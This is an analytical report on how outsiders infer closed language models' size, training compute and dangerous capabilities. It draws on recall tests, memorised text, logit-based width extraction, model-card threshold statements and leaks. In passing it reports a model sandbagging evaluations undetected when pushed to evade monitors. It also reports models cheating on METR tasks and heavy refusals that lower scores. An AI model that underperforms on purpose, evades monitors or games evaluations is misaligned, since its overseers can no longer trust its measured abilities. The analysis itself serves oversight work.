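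Without a penalty, a refusal is scored the same as not knowing the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, 51.1 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent of the questions in the fifth tier, while Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent. It is much more likely that Sonnet 4 declined to give many answers it knew than that Anthropic replaced a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters with one of about 50 billion, as the scores would imply. Similarly, the estimates for Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, while refusals rise. Li therefore treats estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

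Letting a model reason before it answers can also change the result. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points this way, which corresponds to a twelvefold increase in apparent size, although its weights did not change. This is an extreme case, since the average gain across 30 models was 2.3 points.

### Shared mistakes as a sign of shared weights

The same questions can help show whether a developer trained a new version from scratch, because two independently trained models rarely invent the same wrong answer about an obscure person or place. Of the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, the median share with identical answers was zero for pairs from different companies. The share was 56 percent for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro and 89 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The Claude figure agrees with Anthropic's description of 4.1 as a post-training update.

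This matters for estimating compute because an update to an existing model may need only a small fraction of the original training run. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, each successive version shared fewer than 10 percent of its mistakes with the one before, which suggests separate training runs or at least large changes. But each comparison rests on 11 to 48 shared mistakes. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 also gave the same wrong answer to 38 percent of the 21 questions they both missed, though they presumably don't share weights. Training on the same text, or on another model's output, could produce such overlaps.

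### Size from memorised texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it recalls texts that nearly every developer's training data should contain, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The model sees a fragment of 4 to 24 words and has to supply the next word. Larger models do better because they memorise more text. Nikolić measured accuracy on 37 famous texts at six fragment lengths, and used four obscure recent texts to judge how well each model guesses words it hasn't memorised.

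To decide which of two models is larger, Nikolić calculates the difference in their accuracy on each of the 37 famous texts, averaged over the six lengths. If neither model were better overall, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. Nikolić therefore flips the signs of the differences in many combinations and checks how often the total is at least as large as the real one. If this happens less than 5 percent of the time, Nikolić concludes that the more accurate model is larger. Averaging over the lengths first keeps the test from counting one text as six independent pieces of evidence.

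On 19 open dense models, about 91 percent of these conclusions were correct, and the test detected 87 percent of the cases in which one model was larger. A closed model that beats an open one in this test is probably at least as large, which gives a lower bound on its size. Nikolić also fits a curve that converts accuracy into size. When he estimated the size of each of the 19 models from a curve fitted to the other 18, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. He therefore takes half of the curve's estimate as a second lower bound and reports the higher of the two.

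These lower bounds were valid for all 16 open mixtures of experts in the study, but they ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size. For example, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, but its lower bound was 111 billion. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each word, so it predicts famous texts worse than a dense model of the same total size. The pairwise test also can't give a bound above 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest dense model in the comparison.

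The method assumes that all developers trained on the famous texts to about the same extent. Nikolić supports this by showing that the ranking of these texts by difficulty is similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.428 for the obscure texts. This is weaker support than it seems. If one developer had repeated all the classics twice as often as its competitors, the same texts would probably be easy for its model, but the model would predict all of them better and look larger than it is.

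### Where the two methods disagree

Both methods measure memory, but they often give very different sizes for the same closed model. All figures are in billions of parameters. For GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the recall estimates are published scores converted with Li's line.

| Model | Li: estimate and 90% band | Nikolić: curve estimate | Nikolić: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,600 (503–5,100) | 866 | 433 |
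| GPT-5.4 | 1,100 (334–3,400) | 163 | 111 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2,200 (677–6,900) | 122 | 111 |
| GPT-4o | 390 (120–1,250) | 139 | 111 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 (15–160) | 572 | 405 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 250 (77–790) | 17 | 9 |

Nikolić offers only the lower bounds as results for closed models, and most of them are compatible with Li's bands. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4, whose lower bound is far above the whole band from factual recall. This gap supports the explanation that refusals lowered the model's score.

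The two methods also rank models differently by size. GPT-4.1 is larger than Claude Opus 4.6 when size is estimated from factual recall, but about one-seventh its size when estimated from memorised text. GPT-4.1 might be a mixture of experts that stores a great deal but uses few parameters per word. Guessing might also raise its factual recall score, because it almost never declines to answer, while Claude models often do. An outsider can't tell how much each explanation contributes, so neither ranking is reliable by itself.

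### The width of GPT-3.5 Turbo

In early 2024, two teams found a way to measure part of a closed model's architecture almost exactly. Just before a language model chooses a token, it represents the text so far as a list of d numbers, called h. The length of this list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The model then multiplies h by a fixed table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

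scores = W h

GPT-3.5 Turbo has about 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so each output contains about 100,000 scores. But every output is a weighted sum of the columns of W, and W has only d columns, where d is the model's width. With a width of 1, all outputs would lie on a line, and with a width of 2, on a plane. In general, at most d outputs can be linearly independent, and any further output is a combination of those, so counting the independent outputs gives the width.

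Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that between 4,600 and 4,650 of them were linearly independent. They estimated the model's true width at 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and corrupted outputs could only have raised the count.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method with OpenAI's permission and found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, all confirmed by OpenAI. OpenAI also confirmed the paper's results for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo but asked that the numbers not be published, so the estimate of 4,096 has no public confirmation. The width of babbage-002 is not a power of two, which weakens the argument for rounding down. The measured range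 also includes 4,608, the width of Google's Gemma 2 27B. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make such measurements harder.

Even an exact width doesn't give the number of parameters, because a model can have more or fewer layers. Finlayson and colleagues note that most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, and suggest a similar number of active parameters for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's factual recall suggests about 250 billion parameters in total. Both estimates could be right if the model is a mixture of experts, but its width can't confirm that.

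### Training compute from public records

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, maintains a public database of training compute. If a developer has published a model's parameters and tokens, Epoch can use the 6ND rule. Otherwise, it can start from the hardware:

compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Llama 3.1 405B allows the two methods to be compared, because Meta published the inputs for both. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 and a utilisation of around 40 percent. The H100 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which gives a total of 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The parameter and token counts, 405 billion and 15.6 trillion, give 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the two methods agree to within about 16 percent.

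For a closed model, an outsider may have only a news report about a cluster or a budget. If a run cost $100 million and chips rented for $2 an hour, the money would pay for 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 percent utilisation. If the developer actually paid $4 an hour and achieved 30 percent, the estimate falls to 2.7 × 10²⁵. Outsiders can also easily mistake a company's total spending for the cost of one run. Epoch grades the entries in its database as confident, likely or speculative, meaning it is 90 percent sure they are correct to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 respectively.

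A model's price and speed give information about its size. To produce a token, the chips have to read all the weights that the token uses. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so if a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and stores each in one byte, one chip could produce at most about 33 tokens per second for one user, and eight chips up to about 270. A measured speed therefore rules out some combinations of size and hardware, but outsiders usually don't know how many chips are involved or how far the developer has compressed the weights. Li puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of two or more.

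In December 2024, Epoch's Ege Erdil used this kind of evidence to estimate that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, and warned that he could easily be wrong by a factor of two. His estimate is consistent with the lower bound of 111 billion from memorised text and the range of 120 to 1,250 billion from factual recall. Because the methods use different evidence, their agreement makes a figure of a few hundred billion more credible.

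A high price can also suggest that a model is unusually large. Lockwood notes in *GPT 4.5* that GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, and thinks the difference probably reflects size. The price alone is weak evidence, since a company can charge more to limit demand. But OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, also said that training GPT-4.5 required more than one cluster and that the company was aiming for another tenfold jump.

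### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Better estimates of training compute would not always improve estimates of capability. Ranking GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training compute, for example, would put them in the wrong order. GPT-5 used less, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training. Yet on its release in August 2025, GPT-5 set a record on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

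GPT-5 broke with the pattern of OpenAI's earlier releases. Continuing the trend of previous GPT models would have required about 10²⁷ operations for its pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch's Josh You, quoted in the article, believes OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

The comparison depends on what counts as training compute. Epoch counts only the final training run, and thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. It cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. An estimate of the final run's compute leaves out these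 experiments, though a developer can learn from them how to get more ability from a final run of the same size. Epoch's judgement is an inference, since OpenAI has published no compute figure for either model.

Compute still predicts ability when the training method stays about the same. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and which range from 1 to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, which tmychow takes to have used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, scored at least as well as this trend predicts, so it was probably about as good as its pre-training would suggest. GPT-5 surpassed it because OpenAI had found ways to improve a model with less compute, which neither model's size would have shown.

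### What size and compute can still bound

A model's size predicts its factual recall better than its other capabilities. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that recall at a given size improved by only about 0.13 points per month, which could be chance. Sturgeon and Chan tried to overturn this result with several other analyses and could not. If the same relationship between size and recall holds for closed models, an outsider who knows a model's size to within a factor of 3.2 can predict its recall score to within about eight points, not counting the ordinary scatter between models of equal size.

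Scores that depend on reasoning have risen much faster at a given size, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues also found for competition mathematics. Li measured a gain of about two points per month, or 24 points in a year, on the science test GPQA Diamond, so a model's size predicts little about its score on that test without a release date.

This difference matters for dangerous capabilities. A small model probably can't store a large body of obscure technical detail, but it could look the details up with a search tool and might still reason well about them. A large model has room for the material, but its developer may have removed it from the training data. A small size estimate therefore makes it less likely that a model has memorized hazardous details, but size can't show whether the model has a hazardous ability.

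Size also limits where a model can run. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory, so someone who stole its weights would need a server with several specialised chips to run it at a useful speed. A model with 10 billion parameters would take up only 5 gigabytes. An estimate of training compute can be good enough for a regulator to apply a legal threshold. If Epoch grades an estimate "likely", a value above 10²⁶ operations makes it very probable that the model exceeds the European threshold of 10²⁵, but a value of 3 × 10²⁵ leaves this uncertain.

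## What safety statements in model cards imply about capability

Some developers publish statements about dangerous abilities that can't be inferred from a model's size and training compute. Their safety policies define capability thresholds, and their model cards report where a new model stands relative to those thresholds. Because the definitions are public, even a statement without scores narrows down what the model can do, though how much depends on the wording.

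| What the developer states | Lower bound on the ability | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches the threshold | The threshold | The next threshold, if there is one |
| The developer cannot rule out that it does, or treats it as if it does | None, though the model is probably close | The next threshold, if there is one |
| The model does not reach the threshold | None | The threshold, if the tests were good enough |
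| The model is no more capable than another model | None | Whatever the other model can do |

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for cybersecurity capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes obstacles to large-scale hacking. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

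OpenAI's post *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI based this on a few days of tests and on expert opinion. The post also said that OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A reader could conclude that Astra was probably a good deal better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not that it was Critical. The statement also set no upper limit on Astra's ability, because Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's policy.

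The statement still raised the probability that Astra was Critical. In an invented example, an outsider puts that probability at 30 percent before the post. If OpenAI would make such a statement about 95 percent of the models that meet the threshold and 30 percent of the strong models that don't, the probability rises to 58 percent. The same statement is weaker evidence when it comes from a company that raises the alarm earlier. If that company would make it about 60 percent of the strong models that fall short, the probability rises only to 40 percent.

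On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently published serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

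This threshold crossing was measured, so it sets a lower bound on capability, but a lower one than "Critical" may suggest. Meeting either condition is enough, and the published results cover finding flaws and building attacks, not running a whole operation against a defended organisation. They also describe only a few systems, while the definition requires many. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI's judgement for the rest. The label also doesn't distinguish a model that barely meets the threshold from one far above it.

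### Levels assigned as a precaution

OpenAI has assigned models a capability level without concluding that they had reached it. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, while stating in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* similarly describes the model as the first in OpenAI's faster Instant line that the company is "treating as High" in both areas. Anthropic also applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, according to *System card*, an online summary of the model's tests.

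A precautionary level depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on the evidence. If a company believes that releasing a dangerous model without protection would be 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, it should add them whenever the chance of danger is above about 5 percent. A reader who sees only the level can't tell whether the company thought the chance of danger was 5 percent or 95 percent.

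Precaution can also reduce later evidence about capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, the company may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed it. This makes sense for deciding what to release, but it gives outsiders less information about a model's ability just as the model becomes dangerous enough for that information to matter.

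The wording also tends to become more definite over time. OpenAI's August post describes GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models as "assessed at" High, without separating the measured cases from the precautionary ones. An outsider who wants a lower bound on a model's capability is better off checking that model's own card.

### Claude Opus 5.5 between two thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, states that the company treats the model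 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

The lower bound is therefore precautionary, and the card for Mythos 5.1 shows how uncertain that bound is. Anthropic found the model only modestly different from Opus 5.5 in this area. In the card's summary, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. In the body, it writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold, and after the automated tests it concludes only that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" the threshold. Someone who read only the summary would infer a firmer lower bound than the evidence supports.

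The test results are near or above the levels that Anthropic considers notable. On two long virology tasks, where that level is 0.80, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a virology exam with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic plans to drop a DNA design test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory.

Anthropic bases the upper bound on the weaknesses it sees in the model: a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no specialist gave a 4. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but another gave it 0. With so few raters, that spread may reflect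 how each one used the model as much as what the model can do.

Another exercise suggests that the model may be closer to CB-2 than these ratings imply. Five teams, each pairing biologists with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. These specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise was small and involved only defensive planning, with no laboratory work, so it is far from showing that the model can replace a weapons specialist.

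Some of the weaknesses may also come from the version Anthropic tested. The specialists mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the company acknowledges that the calibration problems may be worse there. If so, the finished model is somewhat closer to CB-2 than the ratings imply.

The CB-2 threshold has also changed. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, published by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, CB-2 used to be about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and now requires replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the old wording and not the new one, so "not CB-2" may be a looser upper bound on capability than it was in early 2026.

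### Bounds from comparisons between models

Developers often describe a new model by comparing it with an older one. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, gives the most precise example. Anthropic's policy then required new tests only if a model was notably more capable than its predecessor. To qualify, a model needed either an improvement worth at least four times the effective compute on automated tests in risky areas, or six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. Effective compute expresses an improvement as the extra training compute needed to produce it with unchanged methods. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so a reader who knew Claude Opus 4's results could put a numerical limit on the improvement.

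Most comparisons between models are vague, and an overall comparison can hide large differences in one skill, including a dangerous one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Zvi's blog post *Claude Opus 5*, a close reading of that card, reports that Anthropic's own capability index scored Opus 5 at 162.1 and Fable 5 at 161. Yet Opus 5 could not combine many software exploits the way Mythos 5 can. Zvi attributes this partly to its smaller size and partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid training it on cyber tasks. Outsiders know about that decision only because Anthropic disclosed it.

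A comparison with another model is also less useful to readers who know little about that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states that Opus 4.8 does not go beyond the company's most capable model. If access to that model is restricted, most readers can't test how high this limit is.

Small differences between models can also add up. Anthropic found modest gains from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 and only a modest difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Zvi points out that Anthropic also carries threshold judgements over from one model to the next, treating a new model as past every threshold its predecessors passed, and as below CB-2 because a similar model was. Each step may be reasonable, but the total gain after several steps could be large, and the original judgement would need rechecking.

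Safeguards also give a rough ranking of models by capability. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reports that Opus 5 launched with fairly relaxed restrictions because Anthropic found it less able to exploit software flaws. Opus 5.5 got the stricter protection of Fable 5.1 because its abilities in biology and cybersecurity were comparable to those of Mythos 5.1. But restrictions also depend on how well a company's classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers, separate harmful uses from harmless ones. Anthropic states in its card that the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5, with a temporarily wider margin while it works to reduce false alarms. Tight restrictions may therefore mean that a model is more dangerous, or only that its classifiers are less precise.

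### One model under two names

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for people and organisations it has vetted.

Outsiders therefore know that the restricted version, Mythos 5.1, is the same underlying model as the public one, Fable 5.1. In mathematics or ordinary programming, where the extra safeguards rarely interfere, a score for Fable 5.1 is also a good estimate for Mythos 5.1, so anyone with a public account can measure the restricted version's general ability. Conversely, if Mythos 5.1 can exploit a certain kind of flaw, so can Fable 5.1 when its safeguards fail, and so could a thief who copied the weights.

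Public test results in biology or cybersecurity can't reliably show a difference in capability when the safeguards differ, because they measure the model and its classifiers together. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests on Fable 5 by about 85 percent, though it still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Someone who tested the model on general biology before and after this change could have found a large improvement even if its weights had stayed the same.

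A tester may even be measuring an older model. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra likewise come from Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, rather than from the default version. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, even under attempts to get around its training. A public tester would therefore expect failures whether or not the model had the ability, so those failures are almost worthless as evidence.

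Models with the same weights can differ in ability. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that runs more computation in parallel for each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for Pro's, but OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could change the risk.

A public model supports only weak guesses about internal models with different weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of 15 July, includes a note on unreleased models and a heading about "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2". The heading suggests that Anthropic considered the unnamed "Model 2" important enough to analyse alongside Mythos 5, but readers cannot infer that model's capabilities from the label.

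### Why reported scores are often lower bounds

A model that solves a problem without cheating has shown that it can, but a failure may only mean that the elicitation was poor. Good elicitation involves preventing refusals, supplying suitable tools, allowing enough time and attempts, and sometimes training the model further on similar tasks. Most tests leave out some of these steps, so the score is usually lower than the model's best.

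Refusals are the most obvious problem. Anthropic found that they lowered Mythos 5.1's results with the red teams and on the automated CB-1 tests, so several of the published scores come from the helpful-only version. Even that version occasionally refused dangerous biology tasks or did poorly on them, though Anthropic believes this made little difference. Readers can't always easily tell which version a score describes. Anthropic writes in its summary of the risk findings that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but its detailed account also describes the earlier helpful-only version.

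Tools can matter just as much. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about the card for Claude Opus 4.6, describes a task with a 100-fold speed-up threshold. With one experimental scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up. Anthropic had associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. According to the post, Anthropic then based its conclusion about the model's autonomy mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the tests could no longer rule out the higher level of autonomy.

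The number of attempts has an effect that is easy to calculate. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10 percent success rate has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 99 percent chance in 50. Repeated attempts help an attacker only if each failure is a minor setback and successes are easy to recognise. Both conditions often hold when the attacker can run the target software privately, but in biology each attempt may take weeks of laboratory work.

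Readers also need to know how much computation the model was allowed. In June, Anthropic corrected one entry in the Opus 4.8 card from a limit of a million tokens to an unlimited token budget. The score stayed the same, but a reader who had compared it with a rival's score under a strict limit would not have known that the two models were allowed different amounts of computation.

The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI has mostly seen this when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so the finding isn't evidence that Astra sandbagged in its own capability tests. But it weakens the argument that a low score must reflect the model's real ability because monitors would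 have detected sandbagging.

Some scores overstate a model's capability. The model may have seen the answers in training, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench, or the grading may accept solutions that would fail in practice.

When a model cheats on an evaluation, its score can overstate or understate its capability, depending on how the evaluator counts the cheated runs. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures can underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes can credit it with tasks it might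 have been unable to solve. A threshold of 100 hours would fall inside this range, so a statement that the model was above or below it would mostly reflect the scoring rule.

### What outside evaluators need to know

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe what people outside the company would need to assess a model's dangerous capabilities better. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. The non-public information they consider useful includes details of the training data, the settings in which the company deploys the model, the methods and results of its internal tests, and how its safeguards work. To interpret the test scores properly, for example, evaluators need to know whether the company ran its tests on specially fine-tuned versions of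 the model.

Charnock and colleagues are mainly concerned with false negatives, where a dangerous capability goes undetected. Evaluators who can use only the commercial version face safeguards that hide the full extent of the model's abilities and usage limits that may keep them from collecting enough results. A helpful-only version with the classifiers switched off removes much of this problem. Seeing the model's written reasoning helps evaluators tell a refusal from a real failure. If they can also examine the model's internal workings or fine-tune it, they may find abilities that they would miss with ordinary questions. More time and information also reduce false positives, because evaluators can repeat tests that gave surprising results.

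They propose three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Some internal signals, such as token probabilities | Substantial | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

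The proposal draws on earlier research, company practice and discussions with experts. It contains no experiment measuring how many dangerous capabilities evaluators miss at each level, so it is better evidence of which facts matter than of how much each one matters. Charnock and colleagues also accept that sharing these facts has drawbacks. Details of safeguards could help attackers if leaked, and token probabilities can reveal a model's width, as Carlini and colleagues showed with OpenAI's models.

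Public cards supply only some of this information. Anthropic publishes many internal results for Mythos 5.1 and usually identifies the version tested. The card gives little detail about training data beyond a list of broad sources (public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models), and OpenAI's card for Astra mentions only "diverse datasets". Companies also choose which results to publish. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi complains that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro and parts of Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 describe tests that the companies found informative but omit the results.

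An outside evaluation can fill some of these gaps, but it usually has limits too. Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it through an API for 10 business days, using five tasks related to AI research. Two other evaluators had less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a week according to Charnock and colleagues. METR drafted the published summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR states that it did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold. Its findings are useful evidence about the model's research ability, but they don't independently confirm the upper bound at CB-2.

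## What release files, changelogs and leaked drafts have revealed

Developers choose what goes into a model card, but they have also exposed files about unreleased models by mistake. In most of these cases, somebody found the secret written in a document. This is accidental disclosure, although press reports often make it sound like detective work. Inference means working out a secret from evidence in which it isn't written, as Alchian did with share prices.

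A developer can prevent an accidental disclosure by restricting access to the file, but that wouldn't stop someone from inferring capabilities using only facts the developer published deliberately. A leaked document can be out of date or exaggerated, while an inference can be wrong even when every fact behind it is correct.

### The Mythos draft

On 26 March 2026, Fortune revealed that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*). Anthropic kept the images, documents and pages for its website in a central store, and the software that managed the store made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it as private. Anyone who knew how to send the request could retrieve unpublished files without logging in. Anthropic closed the store after Fortune contacted the company.

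Most of the files seemed to be leftover banners and logos, but one was a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos. Nolan reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic wrote in the draft that it had finished training the model, and that it was larger and more intelligent than the Opus models, until then the company's most powerful. Anthropic claimed "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and described the model as far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities. A spokesperson then confirmed that Anthropic was testing a new model with early customers and considered it a step change.

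The disclosure was accidental, and readers had to infer only whether there were one or two models, because the files used both the names Claude Mythos and Capybara. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the post that differ only in the name. The Capybara version still has Claude Mythos in its subtitle, and both versions give the same explanation of why the name suits the model. Anthropic was almost certainly choosing between two names for one model.

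Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 12 days after the leak, and most of the draft turned out to be accurate. Anthropic's system card reports a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181, according to company figures in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic had planned in the draft to begin with a small group of organisations that defend software, and Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that it gave access to more than 40 organisations. But the draft mentioned making the model cheaper to run before any general release, while the system card explains that Anthropic decided against a general release because the model's capabilities had increased so much.

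Anthropic wrote both documents, so their agreement mainly shows that the company's own assessment hadn't changed. The claim that Mythos was far ahead of every other model is the hardest to check. According to Axios, OpenAI and other companies were already working on models with similar capabilities, and no outsider could compare them with Mythos. The published extracts from the draft contain no test scores, so they supported ranking Mythos above Opus 4.6 in three areas but didn't show how large the difference was.

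Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won't Be Released* considers whether Anthropic leaked the draft on purpose, since it worked as an advertisement. The writer came to think an accident more likely after Anthropic also exposed the source code of one of its main products. If the draft was planted, readers could still learn from it what the company wanted them to believe, but they would have more reason to discount its adjectives.

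The leak gave outsiders only a short lead. The system card published in April contained far more about the model than the leaked draft did. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, notes that the card runs to 244 pages and was the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling.

### The Claude Code package

Anthropic exposed the code of Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on the user's computer and lets a Claude model read files and carry out commands. Developers can download it as a package from npm, a public registry. Before publishing such a package, a company usually merges and scrambles the code files with a program. A source map is a file that links the scrambled code back to the original so that the company's programmers can trace faults.

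On 31 March 2026, developers discovered that version 2.1.88 of the Claude Code package included its source map (VentureBeat, 2026). Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, posted a link to the code, and within hours thousands of developers were studying its roughly 512,000 lines. The source map linked to a complete archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*). Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that no sensitive customer data was exposed. The company had made a similar mistake with an early version of Claude Code in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

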